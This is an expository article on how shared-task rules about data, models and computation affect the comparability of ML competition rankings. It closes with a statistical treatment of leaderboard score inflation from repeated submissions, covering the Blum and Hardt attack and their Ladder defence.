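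One large exception is that teams in the Strict tracks may use an external model from an approved list as a teacher, with no limit on what that model was trained on. The organisers count the text it generates for the competing model towards the word limit, and they forbid teams from passing its weights or word probabilities to the competing model. Gul and colleagues justify the exception by analogy with parents and playmates, who also know more than the child they talk to. The general rules on synthetic text also let teams generate their 100 million words in almost any way they like.

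*Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) shows how much a team can gain from this freedom. Edman and Fraser's entry ranked first in the Multilingual track when they submitted it. They used an outside model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to shorten the English corpus and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. The shortened English was less than a third as long as the original, so all three versions together fit into the budget that the original would have filled.

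Edman and Fraser also measured how each step changed the average score on the public tasks. Without any data preparation, their model scored 39.5. Joining short fragments, such as a speaker saying only "Right", into longer passages raised this to 45.8. Using the outside model to shorten and translate the text raised it to 48.5, and switching to a larger model that took individual characters as input raised it to 50.2. Joining fragments accounts for 6.3 of the 10.7 points gained and the outside model for a modest 2.7, though the outside model was trained on vastly more than 100 million words. The budget limits how much text the competing model is trained on, but not the knowledge used to write that text, which weakens the comparison with children.

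*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a separate competition, had a stricter rule on models. It banned pretrained weights and distillation, though it allowed 102 million words of training data from any source. The winning team, BabyDragon, trained its model partly on 6.76 million words of facts about how Chinese characters sound and are built, which it generated by rule from reference data. The model scored 91.56 on the test of character knowledge. Qwen3-0.6B, which the organisers included only for reference, scored 61.24 despite training on a much larger corpus.

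On language understanding, by contrast, another reference model, BERT-base-Chinese, beat the best entry by 66.00 to 60.99. BabyDragon's advantage was specific to what it had added. Its model did well on a character's structure mainly when the training text contained the relevant facts. The team used its budget very well, which this rule rewards, but its win is weak evidence for a better learning algorithm.

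The two competitions also differ on whether the text used to train a tokeniser, the program that splits text into units for the model, counts towards the budget. Gul and colleagues count it. Song and colleagues placed no restrictions on tokenisers, and they trained the one for their own baselines on about 800 million characters from a separate collection. Two models with a "100-million-word budget" may therefore have drawn on different amounts of text, and readers should check this before comparing their scores.

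### Open data without retrieval

HalluScoring 2026, a task on detecting hallucinations in Arabic answers, required teams to use a fine-tuned generative language model with an openly available base and at most 13 billion parameters (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026). Teams could train on external datasets, and the organisers asked them to disclose which ones they used. Systems could not search the web or retrieve documents during the test, because the organisers wanted the scores to depend on the model itself and not on its access to outside information.

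This makes the systems easier to compare, but it makes the ranking a less valid measure of how well software can detect hallucinations in practice, because a practical detector would look up a date or a quotation, as a human fact-checker does. The ranking is better evidence of how many errors a medium-sized model can catch from memory.

The ban on retrieval applied only during testing, so the open-data rule still let teams look facts up beforehand and train their models on them. The team Hashtag AI used a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, to find difficult facts and build training examples from them. It then submitted a model that ran without the database. The team came second in the subtask on Islamic knowledge.

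### Two scores for each team

TidyLang 2026 was a competition in identifying spoken languages when the same person speaks several of them. The organisers set up two conditions because they wanted to compare new methods fairly and to learn how much additional data could improve the results. In the closed condition, as the entry *Spoken Language Identification with Pre-trained Models and Margin Loss* (2026) explains, teams could train only on the official portion of Tidy-X, a corpus with about 457 hours of speech. In the open condition, they could add other public or private data if they disclosed it.

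Under the TidyLang Challenge's *Evaluation Plan*, every team had to enter the closed condition, while the open one was optional. The organisers scored the same two tasks in both. A team that entered both therefore received a pair of comparable scores. Suppose that two teams did so, with these invented results:

| Team | Closed | Open | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 78 | 8 |
| B | 72 | 75 | 3 |

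Suppose team B leads team A by two points when both use the same training data (the closed ranking), but A leads by three when they can add their own (the open ranking). If the organisers published only the open ranking, readers would correctly conclude that A had the better system, but they might also conclude that A had the better method, which the closed scores contradict.

A single ranking without tracks could be worse still. If A entered only its open system and B only its closed one, A would appear to be six points ahead:

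78 − 72 = (70 − 72) + (78 − 70) = −2 + 8 = 6

The first bracket is the difference between the teams on equal data, and the second is A's gain from extra data. A trails by two points on equal data, and the gain from extra data turns that into a six-point lead. This is also the argument for making the closed condition compulsory. Otherwise, a team with a large private collection would have little reason to enter it, and nobody could calculate how much the extra data helped.

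The pairs don't show why A gained more. It may have found better data, or its method may be better at exploiting large amounts of any data. Telling these apart would require training B's system on A's extra data. A score of 80 would suggest that A's lead came from its data, while a score of 75 would suggest that A's method makes better use of the data. Other researchers can run this experiment only if A shares the data itself, not just a description in a system paper. Gaps of two or three points may also be due to chance, depending on the size of the test set.

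TidyLang lets teams start from foundation models, which are large pretrained models such as Whisper, in both conditions. The data rules cover only the training that comes afterwards, so even the closed condition does not restrict the data used in pretraining. If A and B started from different foundation models, B's lead in the closed condition could come from its choice of model. Organisers could rule this out by prescribing one model, as in the compression task, but then they would not find out whether another model suits the problem better.

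### The case for open data and the case against

The strongest reason for allowing any data is that people who need a translation want the best one, whatever the system learned from. A constrained ranking for 2025 would have left out Gemini 2.5 Pro, and anyone who saw only that table would have had a false idea of what machine translation could do that year.

Supporters also expect open rules to bring in more participants, since a small group can fine-tune an existing model but can't train a large one from scratch. WMT25 had a record 36 teams, and most of them used large language models, usually by fine-tuning. But participation had been growing before the rules changed, so the new rules may not be the reason. WMT says the constrained track is also meant to lower the barrier to entry, by letting teams compete against systems in the same category. A student group is more likely to enter if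 its system isn't ranked against Google's. Both arguments are sound, and a task can address both by offering an open track and a constrained one.

WMT's constrained track requires teams to release their weights, so others can build on their systems. For 2026, WMT recommends that newcomers start from the previous year's constrained entries, including the winning Hunyuan model, and links to a tutorial. This weakens another argument for letting teams use any data and models, which is that everyone benefits from the better systems that result. Other teams can't build on an unconstrained winner that stays secret.

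The main objection to open rules is that they add to the advantage of rich teams. One reply is that a small model with suitable training can still beat a large general one. The SIGTURK 2026 task was on translating scientific terms from English into Turkish. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2, the organisers' best baseline, at correcting whole translations. This shows that size alone doesn't decide such a contest. It is weaker evidence about money, because a well-funded team could do better with GPT-5.2 than the baseline did.

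Closed rules don't remove rich groups' advantage either. Gul and colleagues concede that these groups can still try more settings and build more prototypes under BabyLM's limits, but argue that the winning method will at least be cheap enough for others to reproduce in later years. That is a good reason to prefer a budget if the aim is to spread methods.

Another objection is contamination, which is harder to rule out the more text a team uses. Organisers can address this by writing new tests. The news articles in the WMT25 test, for example, dated from February 2025, so they could not have been in the training data of models finished before then. But new tests cost money every year, and a model's training data may be more recent than its developer discloses.

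TidyLang dealt with the problem by banning the riskiest source. Its data come from Mozilla Common Voice, a public collection of recordings by volunteers, and teams may not train on any other part of that collection in either condition. This precaution is sensible and easy to adopt, and organisers can combine it with almost any open-data rule. The ban doesn't cover any recordings used to pretrain a foundation model, because the organisers exempt that stage.

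### How far can organisers check?

Some rules are easy to verify. Anyone with a model's weights can count its parameters. In HalluScoring, teams submitted program notebooks to the organisers, who ran them on the hidden test set and could therefore see which model a system loaded and whether it called a search tool. BabyLM teams must provide a download link for any custom corpus, every text that an external model generated for them, and copies of the model saved at set points during training. The organisers can then recount the words and check whether the model's progress looks plausible.

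Organisers don't always enforce a rule that they could check. HalluScoring required generative models, yet both winners of the detection task used encoders, which classify text and don't write any. REGLAT, which came first on unfamiliar questions, combined three encoders, and NAMAA, which came first on answers from unfamiliar language models, used one. Alansari and colleagues ranked both teams like everyone else. They had also handed out encoders as starter code, so the teams had good reason to think that these were acceptable. The three teams that did use generative models took the last three places in both rankings, so following the written rule put a team at a disadvantage to most of its rivals.

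Contradictory wording can mislead participants. The TidyLang Challenge's *Submission Guidelines* call the event an "open-condition challenge" in which teams may train on any public or private dataset, but two rules later they make the closed condition compulsory. A team that read only the paragraph on data could break the closed-condition rule in good faith.

A claim that a model learned only from certain data is the hardest thing to verify, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the full training set from the finished weights. The best available check is to repeat the training with the declared data and see whether the score is about the same. This is realistic for the small models in a BabyLM competition. Song and colleagues reproduced the winning result in their track on predicting brain activity before they gave the award, and passed over two entries with higher raw scores that had not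 met the conditions. WMT's organisers could hardly retrain dozens of systems with up to 20 billion parameters, and even then they would have to accept the pretrained model without repeating its training.

Under WMT's 2025 definition, a system without public training information counted as unconstrained, so the burden of proof was on the team. This gives teams a reason to disclose their training information but doesn't ensure that the disclosure is complete. Of the 43 teams that registered in 2025, seven withdrew or were disqualified. Kocmi and colleagues give only the combined number, so readers can't tell how often the organisers caught teams breaking the rules. Private data are even harder to check. If a team in TidyLang's open condition trains on recordings it can't share, the organisers have to rely on the team's own description.

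## Can different kinds of system be compared in one ranking?

Looser rules on data and models allow more kinds of system into the same ranking. CRAC 2026, the task on finding which expressions refer to the same thing, received ten systems from eight teams. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for all ten on the same 27 datasets. The scores below are averages of several F1 measures, and a perfect score is 100.

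| System | Method | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorPipeEnsemble | Seven fine-tuned encoders, with their predictions averaged | 42 billion in total | 77.1 |
| LLM-LatticeNLP | Fine-tuned Gemma 3, which rewrites the text with labels | 27 billion | 74.3 |
| DAggerCoref | Three fine-tuned stages built on a small encoder | 0.6 billion | 67.6 |
| Baseline | The organisers' older neural system | Under 1 billion | 54.5 |
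| LLM-Landcore | Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted with a few examples | Undisclosed | 46.2 |
| AUKBC-MULCRF | A statistical model with hand-chosen clues and no neural network | Not reported | 35.2 |

These scores are comparable in that every system processed the same texts and the same program scored the output. But the teams chose their own base models, training methods, prompts and computing power, so readers can't tell which of these caused a difference in scores.

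LatticeNLP beat Landcore by 28 points, for example, and Novák and colleagues attributed this to fine-tuning. That is probably the main reason, but the two teams also used different models, and Landcore handled omitted words badly. Spanish and Polish speakers can leave out "he" where the verb makes it clear, and a system has to restore the word before linking it to anyone. LatticeNLP led by an average of 32 points on the 11 datasets where omitted words count and by 25 points on the other 16, which suggests that they explain only a small part of the gap. The effect of the model is harder to estimate, because no team fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 or entered Gemma 3 with only a prompt.

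### Separate tracks by method

One remedy is to rank each kind of system separately. CRAC has had a track for large language models (LLMs) since 2025. According to *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2025), the organisers also introduced a plain-text data format for LLMs that year. Under the 2026 rules, a system in the LLM track must rely mainly on a model that generates text, but the team may prompt it, fine-tune it or let it choose its own prompts. The model must do the whole task without the organisers' baselines or other outside tools. All other systems go into the unconstrained track, and CRAC may move a system there if it breaks the LLM rules.

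The boundary between the tracks depends on how a system works, not on its size. Any system that removes a model's decoder, the part that writes text, goes in the unconstrained track. CorPipe, the largest openly described system in the competition, uses only the encoder of umT5, so it competed against the "traditional" methods.

Because both tracks used the same test, Novák and colleagues could also compare the tracks' winners. They conclude that LLMs still can't beat the best encoder-based systems, although the gap has shrunk from 13 points to less than 3 in a year. But that conclusion depends on a single team. CorPipe's three entries were the only encoder-based systems to score above 70, and LatticeNLP beat the next-best encoder-based system, DAggerCoref, by almost 7 points. Without CorPipe's entries, LLMs would have appeared to have overtaken encoders.

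Teams in the unconstrained track could start from texts in which the organisers' program had already restored the omitted words, but teams in the LLM track had to restore the words themselves.

Even within a track, systems may do slightly different jobs. LatticeNLP marked only the main word of each expression, such as "composer" in "the German composer". The official metric checks only that word. PortNLP, third in the LLM track, marked whole expressions. When Novák and colleagues required the whole expression to match, LatticeNLP's score fell from 74.3 to 41.8, and PortNLP took first place with 65.3.

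Narrower tracks would remove some of these differences but leave fewer systems to compare in each. The LLM track had four entries, and only Landcore relied on prompting alone, so it would have had no competitors in a track for prompted models.

### Baselines run by the organisers

Keeping the same baseline lets readers roughly compare results across years, even when the datasets change. CRAC's organisers have kept the design of their coreference baseline for years and retrain it on each new release of the data. In 2026, the winner scored 41% above the baseline. The best LLM system scored 36% above it, up from 12% the year before.

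The method works only if new data affect the baseline and the other systems to a similar degree. In 2026, a conversion error removed some labels from a new Latin dataset, on which the baseline scored 6.8 and the winner 62.6. After the organisers corrected the error, the baseline reached 37 in a preliminary test. That correction alone would raise the baseline's overall average by about 1.1 points and cut the winner's lead from 41% to about 39%, if the winner's score stayed the same.

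Organisers can also run well-known models themselves. Of the 60 systems in WMT's 2025 translation task, 36 came from teams and 24 from the organisers, who collected translations from 20 LLMs, one older translation model and three online services. Kocmi and colleagues used one script for all the LLMs. It sent each model a whole document at once, with a generic instruction and no worked examples, and set the randomness of the output to zero. If a model lost the paragraph breaks, the script sent the text again one paragraph at a time.

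Using the same prompt for every model can put some at a disadvantage. TowerLLM and EuroLLM are specialised models tuned to particular translation instructions, so they may do worse with a generic prompt. Kocmi and colleagues marked these models in the results to warn readers. The fallback to single paragraphs also affected some models more than others. GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the material as whole documents, but Llama 3.1 8B translated only 27% that way, so Llama usually had less context.

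The settings weren't identical either. The organisers switched off reasoning for Qwen3-235B to prevent errors in collecting its output, but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote about 16 million tokens (short pieces of text) compared with Qwen's 3 million. Gemini's translations cost about $251 and Qwen's $2.50. Some of the difference between their scores may therefore come from the reasoning setting. Organisers could instead ask each developer for the best prompt and settings, but then the ranking would also depend on how much effort each developer put in.

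Organiser-run models are most useful for working out how much a team's changes contributed when the team has built on the same model. Three of the WMT25 systems used Gemma 3 12B. The figures below are from the preliminary ranking by Kocmi and colleagues, which combined automatic scores into a scale where 1 is best and higher numbers are worse.

| System | Method | English–Czech | English–Egyptian Arabic | English–Bhojpuri |
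|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | The organisers' generic prompt | 13.4 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| IRB-MT | Several prompted steps, no training | 12.6 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| UvA-MT | Fine-tuning with synthetic data | 6.4 | 4.1 | 28.4 |

The more elaborate prompting helped only slightly. Fine-tuning greatly improved results in Czech and Arabic, but in Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, the fine-tuned system did far worse than the original model. The comparison uses only automatic scores, because the organisers did not select Gemma-3-12B for human judging in any of the three language pairs. Still, it is much better evidence about fine-tuning than a comparison between UvA-MT and a system built on another model.

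### One team's own runs

A team can get closer to the cause by changing one part of its own system at a time. Straka (2026), in *CorPipe at CRAC 2026*, did this for the winning coreference system. He started with a single encoder of about half a billion parameters, which scored 72.32. Replacing it with one ten times larger added 3.63 points, averaging seven such models added 0.93, and a better program for restoring omitted words added 0.23:

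72.32 + 3.63 + 0.93 + 0.23 = 77.11

Most of the improvement came from the larger model. The ensemble needs seven times the computation of a single model and gains less than one point.

These figures also help explain CorPipe's 9.5-point lead over DAggerCoref. CorPipe's smallest entry, which is about the same size as DAggerCoref, led by 4.8 points. That remaining lead could come from the design, the training or the choice of encoder. Some of it comes from omitted words, which CorPipe restored with the organisers' program and DAggerCoref with its own. On the Turkish dataset, where omissions are frequent, CorPipe's smallest entry led by 27 points, which accounts for about one of the 4.8 points.

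Straka's comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the smaller encoder belongs to a related but different model family and he adjusted the training settings to model size. However, he also tested three sizes within the umT5 family, which scored 69.19, 74.80 and 75.95. These scores support the conclusion that size helps, though by less with each increase.

Such experiments need a lot of computing power. Straka trained ten copies of each model, and one copy of the largest took 36 hours on an H100, a powerful graphics processor. A team with barely enough computing power to train its entry once can't run them. The results also apply only to the system tested, so another team might gain more or less from a larger encoder.

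### A common limit on computation

Organisers can make the contest less dependent on money by giving every system the same hardware and time. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition of this kind. Its test came from the International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL), where secondary-school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. In a typical problem, students see some sentences in Komnzo, a language of Papua New Guinea, with English translations, and must translate new ones.

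The systems had to solve the five problems of the 2026 Individual Contest. Members of the olympiad's jury uploaded the problems to a private dataset, and neither the teams nor the other organisers saw them. Submissions closed on 26 July, the day the olympiad began, so no model could have learned the answers in training.

The organisers divided the problems' 14 tasks into eight development tasks and six test tasks. During the month-long competition, teams saw only their scores on the development tasks. The private leaderboard decided the final ranking. It covered both groups, except for one task that asked only for an explanation, so the final score included tasks on which teams had already received feedback.

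Each team submitted a model and a script in a public repository on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The organisers ran the script for at most 30 minutes, without internet access, on a single T4, a modest graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. A team could make ten submissions a day and had to choose two for the private leaderboard. In a shorter account on Cohere's website, Sánchez and colleagues explain that they set the limits to advance open research, which they thought would not happen if every team relied on the largest proprietary models.

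Forty-six teams made 731 submissions, 43% of them in the last 48 hours. One in five failed to run, usually because of mismatched software libraries or errors in the script. Only 27 failed because they ran out of time or memory.

The organisers combined two measures. Exact match counts only answers that are completely right, while chrF gives partial credit for the right sequences of characters. The final score is their geometric mean:

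score = √(chrF × exact match)

The strongest baseline scored √(19.70 × 4.49) = 9.40. The winning team, arvindcr4, scored √(31.57 × 12.41) = 19.79 with a version of the same model, Qwen2.5-14B, compressed to fit on the T4. Its chrF was 60% higher than the baseline's, and its exact match was almost three times as high.

Of the 42 teams with a scored final submission, 29 chose this model, although no rule required it. It was the largest that fitted within the limits, and the organisers had presented it in an introductory session. As a result, many of the differences between teams had to come from how they ran the model.

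The organisers' 14-billion-parameter baseline may have been easier to beat than it looks, because they prompted it to reason step by step, whereas the top seven teams all reused the plain prompt from two smaller baselines. A baseline with 3.35 billion parameters also beat one with 7 billion, by 8.12 to 7.10. Sánchez and colleagues credit careful prompting, but the two baselines differed in both prompt and model, so either could be the reason.

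To find out which techniques helped, Sánchez and colleagues looked for teams that had submitted runs both with and without a given technique, and compared each team's average score with the technique to its average score without it.

| Technique | Average change in score | Teams compared |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling several answers and taking a vote | +2.08 | 21 |
| Retrying or reformatting bad answers | +1.40 | 14 |
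| Chain-of-thought, or writing out the reasoning first | −1.55 | 25 |
| Asking for answers in JSON, a structured data format | −4.66 | 10 |

Comparing runs within a team prevents a technique from looking good just because better teams favour it, but it doesn't isolate the technique's effect. If a team introduced voting in the last week along with a better program for extracting answers, the calculation would attribute both improvements to voting. Teams also tend to get better during a competition, so a technique they adopt late will look more useful than it is, and one they try early and drop will look less useful.

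The result for chain-of-thought also depends on the time limit. According to Sánchez and colleagues, written reasoning used up the 30 minutes and made the answer harder to extract. When they ran a larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B, without that limit, it scored 26.7 with its reasoning mode on and 19.4 with it off. But on an older collection of olympiad problems, the two modes scored almost the same, 15.9 and 15.8. A common time limit makes systems easier to compare, but the method that scores best under it may not score best without it.

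### Public code and identical entries

Because the repositories were public throughout the competition, teams could copy each other's code. The rules forbade teams to merge after submitting individually, but the organisers didn't prevent this copying. The entries in first and fifth place ran the same script, apart from spacing, yet scored 19.79 and 16.73.

Sánchez and colleagues attribute the three-point difference to variation between runs. The script drew some answers at random and adjusted their length to the time remaining, so its output could differ each time. Variation of that size could easily have changed the order of the top four, which were less than two points apart, but it can't plausibly explain the winner's ten-point lead over the baseline.

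Copying also makes it harder to learn from what the best entries had in common. Six of the top seven removed a default penalty that discourages a model from repeating itself, a sensible change for languages with many repeated letters. This would be good evidence that the change helped if the teams had discovered it independently, but some may have copied it from a leading entry along with the rest of the script.

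Sánchez and colleagues accept that building on other people's work is in the spirit of open research, but note that some teams may not have credited their sources. Open code probably raised the scores. Organisers who also want to know who invented a method, or whether several teams reached it independently, could keep the repositories private until the deadline.

### Models without the limits

The organisers also tested 15 existing models without the competition's limits. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 75.1, followed by Gemini 3.6 Flash with 56.4 and GPT 5.6 Sol with 52.2. The large open models ranged from 45.2 for Kimi K2.6 to 10.6 for MiniMax M3. Among the four mid-size models, with about 30 billion parameters each, Gemma 4 31B did best with 23.2.

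The competition winner therefore beat several larger models, and Sánchez and colleagues conclude that scale did not determine capability. This comparison favours the winner, because the teams spent up to a month adapting their systems to these tasks and their answer format. The larger models received a general prompt, and many formatted their answers wrongly. GLM 4.7 Flash scored zero, but only about a fifth of its responses had the right number of lines. The organisers' program for cleaning up the models' answers raised Claude's score from 61.0 to 75.1. Qwen 3.8 27B, a newer mid-size model in the same results table, scored 39.8 with reasoning on, twice the winner's score.

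The average also hides differences between problems. None of the top ten competition entries got an exact match on Iquito, a language of Peru, although that problem was only moderately difficult for the larger models. Those models did worst on Yélî Dnye, which is spoken on an island in Papua New Guinea.

Members of the olympiad's jury then graded five sets of solutions without knowing which system had written them. They used the same criteria as for the students, which give points for explaining the rules of the language as well as for correct answers.

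| System | Automatic score | Jury score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56.4 | 60.5 |
| Best of four mid-size models | 33.5 | 20.3 |
| arvindcr4 (1st in the competition) | 19.8 | 5.9 |
| cabanosss (11th in the competition) | 14.6 | 2.5 |

Claude's score was enough for a gold medal and would have placed it fourth among the 255 students. Gemini reached silver level, while both competition entries would have finished in the bottom 5%. For the third row, the organisers consulted the official solutions to pick the best of four models' answers for each task, so it isn't a system anyone could use.

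The jury and the automatic score ranked the five systems in the same order, but the systems are so far apart that this agreement is weak evidence that the automatic score could rank the top ten correctly. The automatic score also understated the gaps between systems. Claude scored about four times as much as arvindcr4 on the automatic measure and more than thirteen times as much with the jury. The automatic score didn't penalize bad explanations, and it gave weak systems partial credit for wrong answers. Since the jury didn't grade the baseline, nobody knows whether the winner's doubled score would have earned it more points from human judges.

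Even when the problems are unseen, the strongest models may already have known something about the languages. Sánchez and colleagues tested this by removing the language's name and background from the problems and running seven models again, three times each. No model's score changed by more than chance could explain. The average score for Yélî Dnye fell by 5.8 points, but that language's name is itself a clue, because "dnye" means "language". This test is better evidence than a comparison between models, because each model was given the same problems with only the background information changed.

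### Choosing a system and testing a method

People who want to use one of the systems can choose from a mixed ranking without knowing why a system did well, provided that the test resembles their own material and they are able to run the system. The overall winner may not be their best choice. In CRAC 2026, LatticeNLP beat CorPipeEnsemble on Ancient Hebrew by 79.8 to 74.5 and on Dutch novels by 77.4 to 74.7. Someone working with many languages but only one graphics processor might prefer the single CorPipe model, which scored less than a point below the ensemble.

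A mixed ranking can suggest what to test when researchers are deciding which method to develop. LatticeNLP and UWB finished first and second in CRAC's LLM track, half a point apart, and both relied mainly on Gemma 3 27B. To save computation, UWB processed four of the datasets through a window that moved along the text. It did worse than LatticeNLP on all four, including by almost 20 points on a collection of French novels. Without those four datasets, UWB would have led by 1.2 points on average, so the window may be why it finished second.

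But other explanations are possible. Three of the four datasets contain long documents, which may have exposed some other weakness, and UWB also used two smaller models alongside Gemma 3 27B. LatticeNLP also worked through documents a few sentences at a time, so the problem might be the way UWB's window carried information forward. To find out, UWB would have to run the same fine-tuned model on the same novels with and without the window.

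## Why do repeated submissions inflate scores?

Two IOL-AI entries that ran the same script finished three points apart. A team that submitted this script several times could have kept the highest score without improving anything. This kind of luck helps any team that reports the best of several runs, even if it sees no scores until the end. A team that sees each score before preparing its next run can inflate its result much further, because the scores contain information about the hidden labels.

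### The best of several runs

Suppose a system answers 70% of questions correctly, measured over an endless supply of questions like those in the test. This is its true accuracy, p. The organisers can only use n questions, say 1,000, and a different 1,000 would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much the score varies from one such test to another. Each answer is right with probability p, so it has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging over n independent answers divides the variance by n:

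standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.70 × 0.30/1,000) ≈ 0.0145

That is 1.45 percentage points, so about two thirds of such tests would give a score between 68.5% and 71.5%.

Now suppose the team submits two systems, both with a true accuracy of 70%, and reports the higher score:

higher score = average of the two scores + half the gap between them

The average of the two scores is correct in the long run. The higher score is above that average whenever the two scores differ, so it is too high in the long run. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to overstate the performance behind it, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, derives the same bias from a general property of the maximum.

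To find its size for k systems, imagine drawing k numbers from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and writing down the largest. The average of this largest number over many repetitions is the expected maximum, m_k. It is 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. As *Decision System Engineering* (2026) explains for equally good candidates, the winner's score is too high on average by this number times the standard error:

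inflation = m_k × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For systems with a true accuracy of 70% whose errors are independent of each other, this gives:

| Runs | Inflation with 1,000 test items | Inflation with 200 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 3 | 1.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 3.6 points | 8.1 points |

A team that reports the best of ten runs on 1,000 items would score 72.2% on average, although none of its systems has a true accuracy above 70%. The first few extra runs inflate the score most. Going from one run to ten adds 2.2 points, and going from ten to a hundred adds only 1.4.

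### Similar runs and unequal runs

The table overstates the inflation for most teams, because one team's runs are rarely independent. Two versions of a system with slightly different prompts will get mostly the same questions wrong. If the test happens to contain unusually easy questions, both scores rise together, so this shared luck doesn't add to the inflation from picking the higher score. The inflation comes only from the part of the error that differs between runs. If the correlation between any two runs is r, this part accounts for a fraction 1 − r of the variance, so the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r).

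If the correlation between runs is 0.8 and their true accuracy is 70%, exactly one of two runs is right on about 84 of the 1,000 questions. The factor is √0.2, or about 0.45, so ten runs inflate the best score by 1.0 point instead of 2.2, and a hundred runs by 1.6 instead of 3.6. Shared luck can still move the score up or down by a point or more, but it gives no advantage to a team that submits often.

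Runs may also differ in quality, so the run with the best score may be both better and luckier than the others. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows how to separate the two effects. If true differences in quality account for a share h² of the variance between scores, then on average the same share of the winner's lead over the other runs is real. Suppose that true quality and luck each have a standard deviation of 1.45 points, so h² is one half. The best of ten independent runs then scores about 3.2 points above the average run, and about 1.6 of those points are real. The team is right to prefer this run, but its published score is still about 1.6 points too high.

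In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) used the test data to choose the best of 30 training configurations for each model and found that this inflated scores, though usually only slightly.

### How the required test size grows

Organisers can also ask how large the test has to be for every score to be trustworthy at once. The standard answer combines two facts. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an average of n independent results strays far from its true value. The union bound says that the probability of at least one mishap is no greater than the sum of the probabilities of each. For k systems that the teams fixed before anyone drew the test data, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write the result as:

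probability that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

To be 95% sure that every score is within three points of the truth, this formula requires about 2,050 items for one submission, 3,330 for ten, 4,610 for a hundred and 5,890 for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in submissions adds about 1,280 items, because the required size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. The formula may require more items than necessary because it ignores the similarity between runs. If it applied to real leaderboards, organisers could allow thousands of submissions with a modest increase in test items.

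### What changes when teams see their scores

The formula holds only if the systems do not depend on the test data. A team that adjusts its system after reading its score breaks this condition, because the score was computed from the test data and the adjusted system therefore depends on that data too.

The simplest case is a team that makes one change at a time and keeps it if the score rises. Suppose a new prompt lowers true accuracy by one point, and the measured difference between the two versions has a standard error of one point, which is realistic for similar runs on 1,000 items. The new prompt will appear to help about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured effect is too favourable by about 1.5 points on average, according to the calculation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. The team would see a gain of about half a point on average, keep the worse prompt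 and build its next version on it.

When the team gets feedback, the union bound has to cover every system it might have submitted, and that number grows very quickly. A test of 1,000 items has 1,001 possible scores, so the team's second submission could be any of 1,001 systems, depending on the first score, and its third could be any of about a million. The logarithm of the number of possibilities now rises in proportion to the number of submissions, so the guarantee weakens much faster than it would without feedback.

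In an extreme case, a team can use exact scores to work out every label in the test set. Suppose the test has 1,000 items, each with two possible labels. The team submits a file of guesses, changes one answer and submits again. If the score rises by 0.1 points, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. After about 1,000 submissions, the team knows every label and can score 100% without building a system.

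### An attack with random guesses

Blum and Hardt describe a faster attack. Suppose that a version of the hallucination task from the opening section has 1,000 test items, half of which contain a hallucination. The attacker never looks at them, and proceeds as follows:

1. Submit 100 files of random labels, as if tossing a coin for each item.
2. Keep each file that scores above 50%.
3. Take each file that scores below 50% and invert it, changing every "hallucinated" to "not hallucinated" and vice versa.
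4. For each item, let the 100 files vote, and submit the majority's choice.

Blum and Hardt's version discards the files that score below half. The version that inverts them instead, and so uses every file, comes from Zheng's *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) and from the code Hardt published with *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017).

A random file gets 50% on average, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The typical distance from 50% is about 1.3 points. A file that scored 48.7% therefore scores 51.3% after inversion, and the attacker ends up with 100 files that are each right slightly more often than wrong. Voting amplifies this advantage. On a given item, about 51.3 of the 100 votes are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The average is a quarter of a standard deviation above the 50 votes needed for a majority, which makes the majority right on about 60%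 of the items. In general:

expected public score = Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

where Φ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below the given value. On new items, the true accuracy is still 50%, because the labels are coin tosses.

The next table compares this with simply reporting the best of the random files.

| Random files submitted | Best single file | Majority vote after feedback |
|---|---|---|
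| 10 | 52.4% | about 53% |
| 100 | 54.0% | about 60% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | about 79% |

Feedback adds less than a point to what luck alone would give after ten submissions, but more than twenty points after a thousand. The inflation grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items, so the organisers would need about ten test items per submission to keep it at ten points.

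Rounding the displayed scores does little to prevent this. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works as long as each displayed score is within 1/√n of the exact one, which is 3.2 points for 1,000 items. A private leaderboard exposes the attacker. In their simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 labels determined the public score, and the final file was no better than chance on the other 8,000. But other teams would have spent the competition trying to beat an inflated score.

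An honest team can inflate its score without realising it. If it trains many variants of a system, keeps those that scored well on the leaderboard and combines them by voting, part of the gain will come from selecting chance matches with the test labels, as happens with coin tosses.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to give teams less feedback. Their algorithm, the Ladder, has one setting, a step size η (the Greek letter eta), such as one point. They wrote it for error rates. For accuracy, it works like this:

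1. Before the first submission, set the displayed score R to minus infinity, so that any submission will beat it.
2. Receive a submission and compute its score s on the hidden labels.
3. If s is greater than R + η, round s to the nearest multiple of η and make this the new R.
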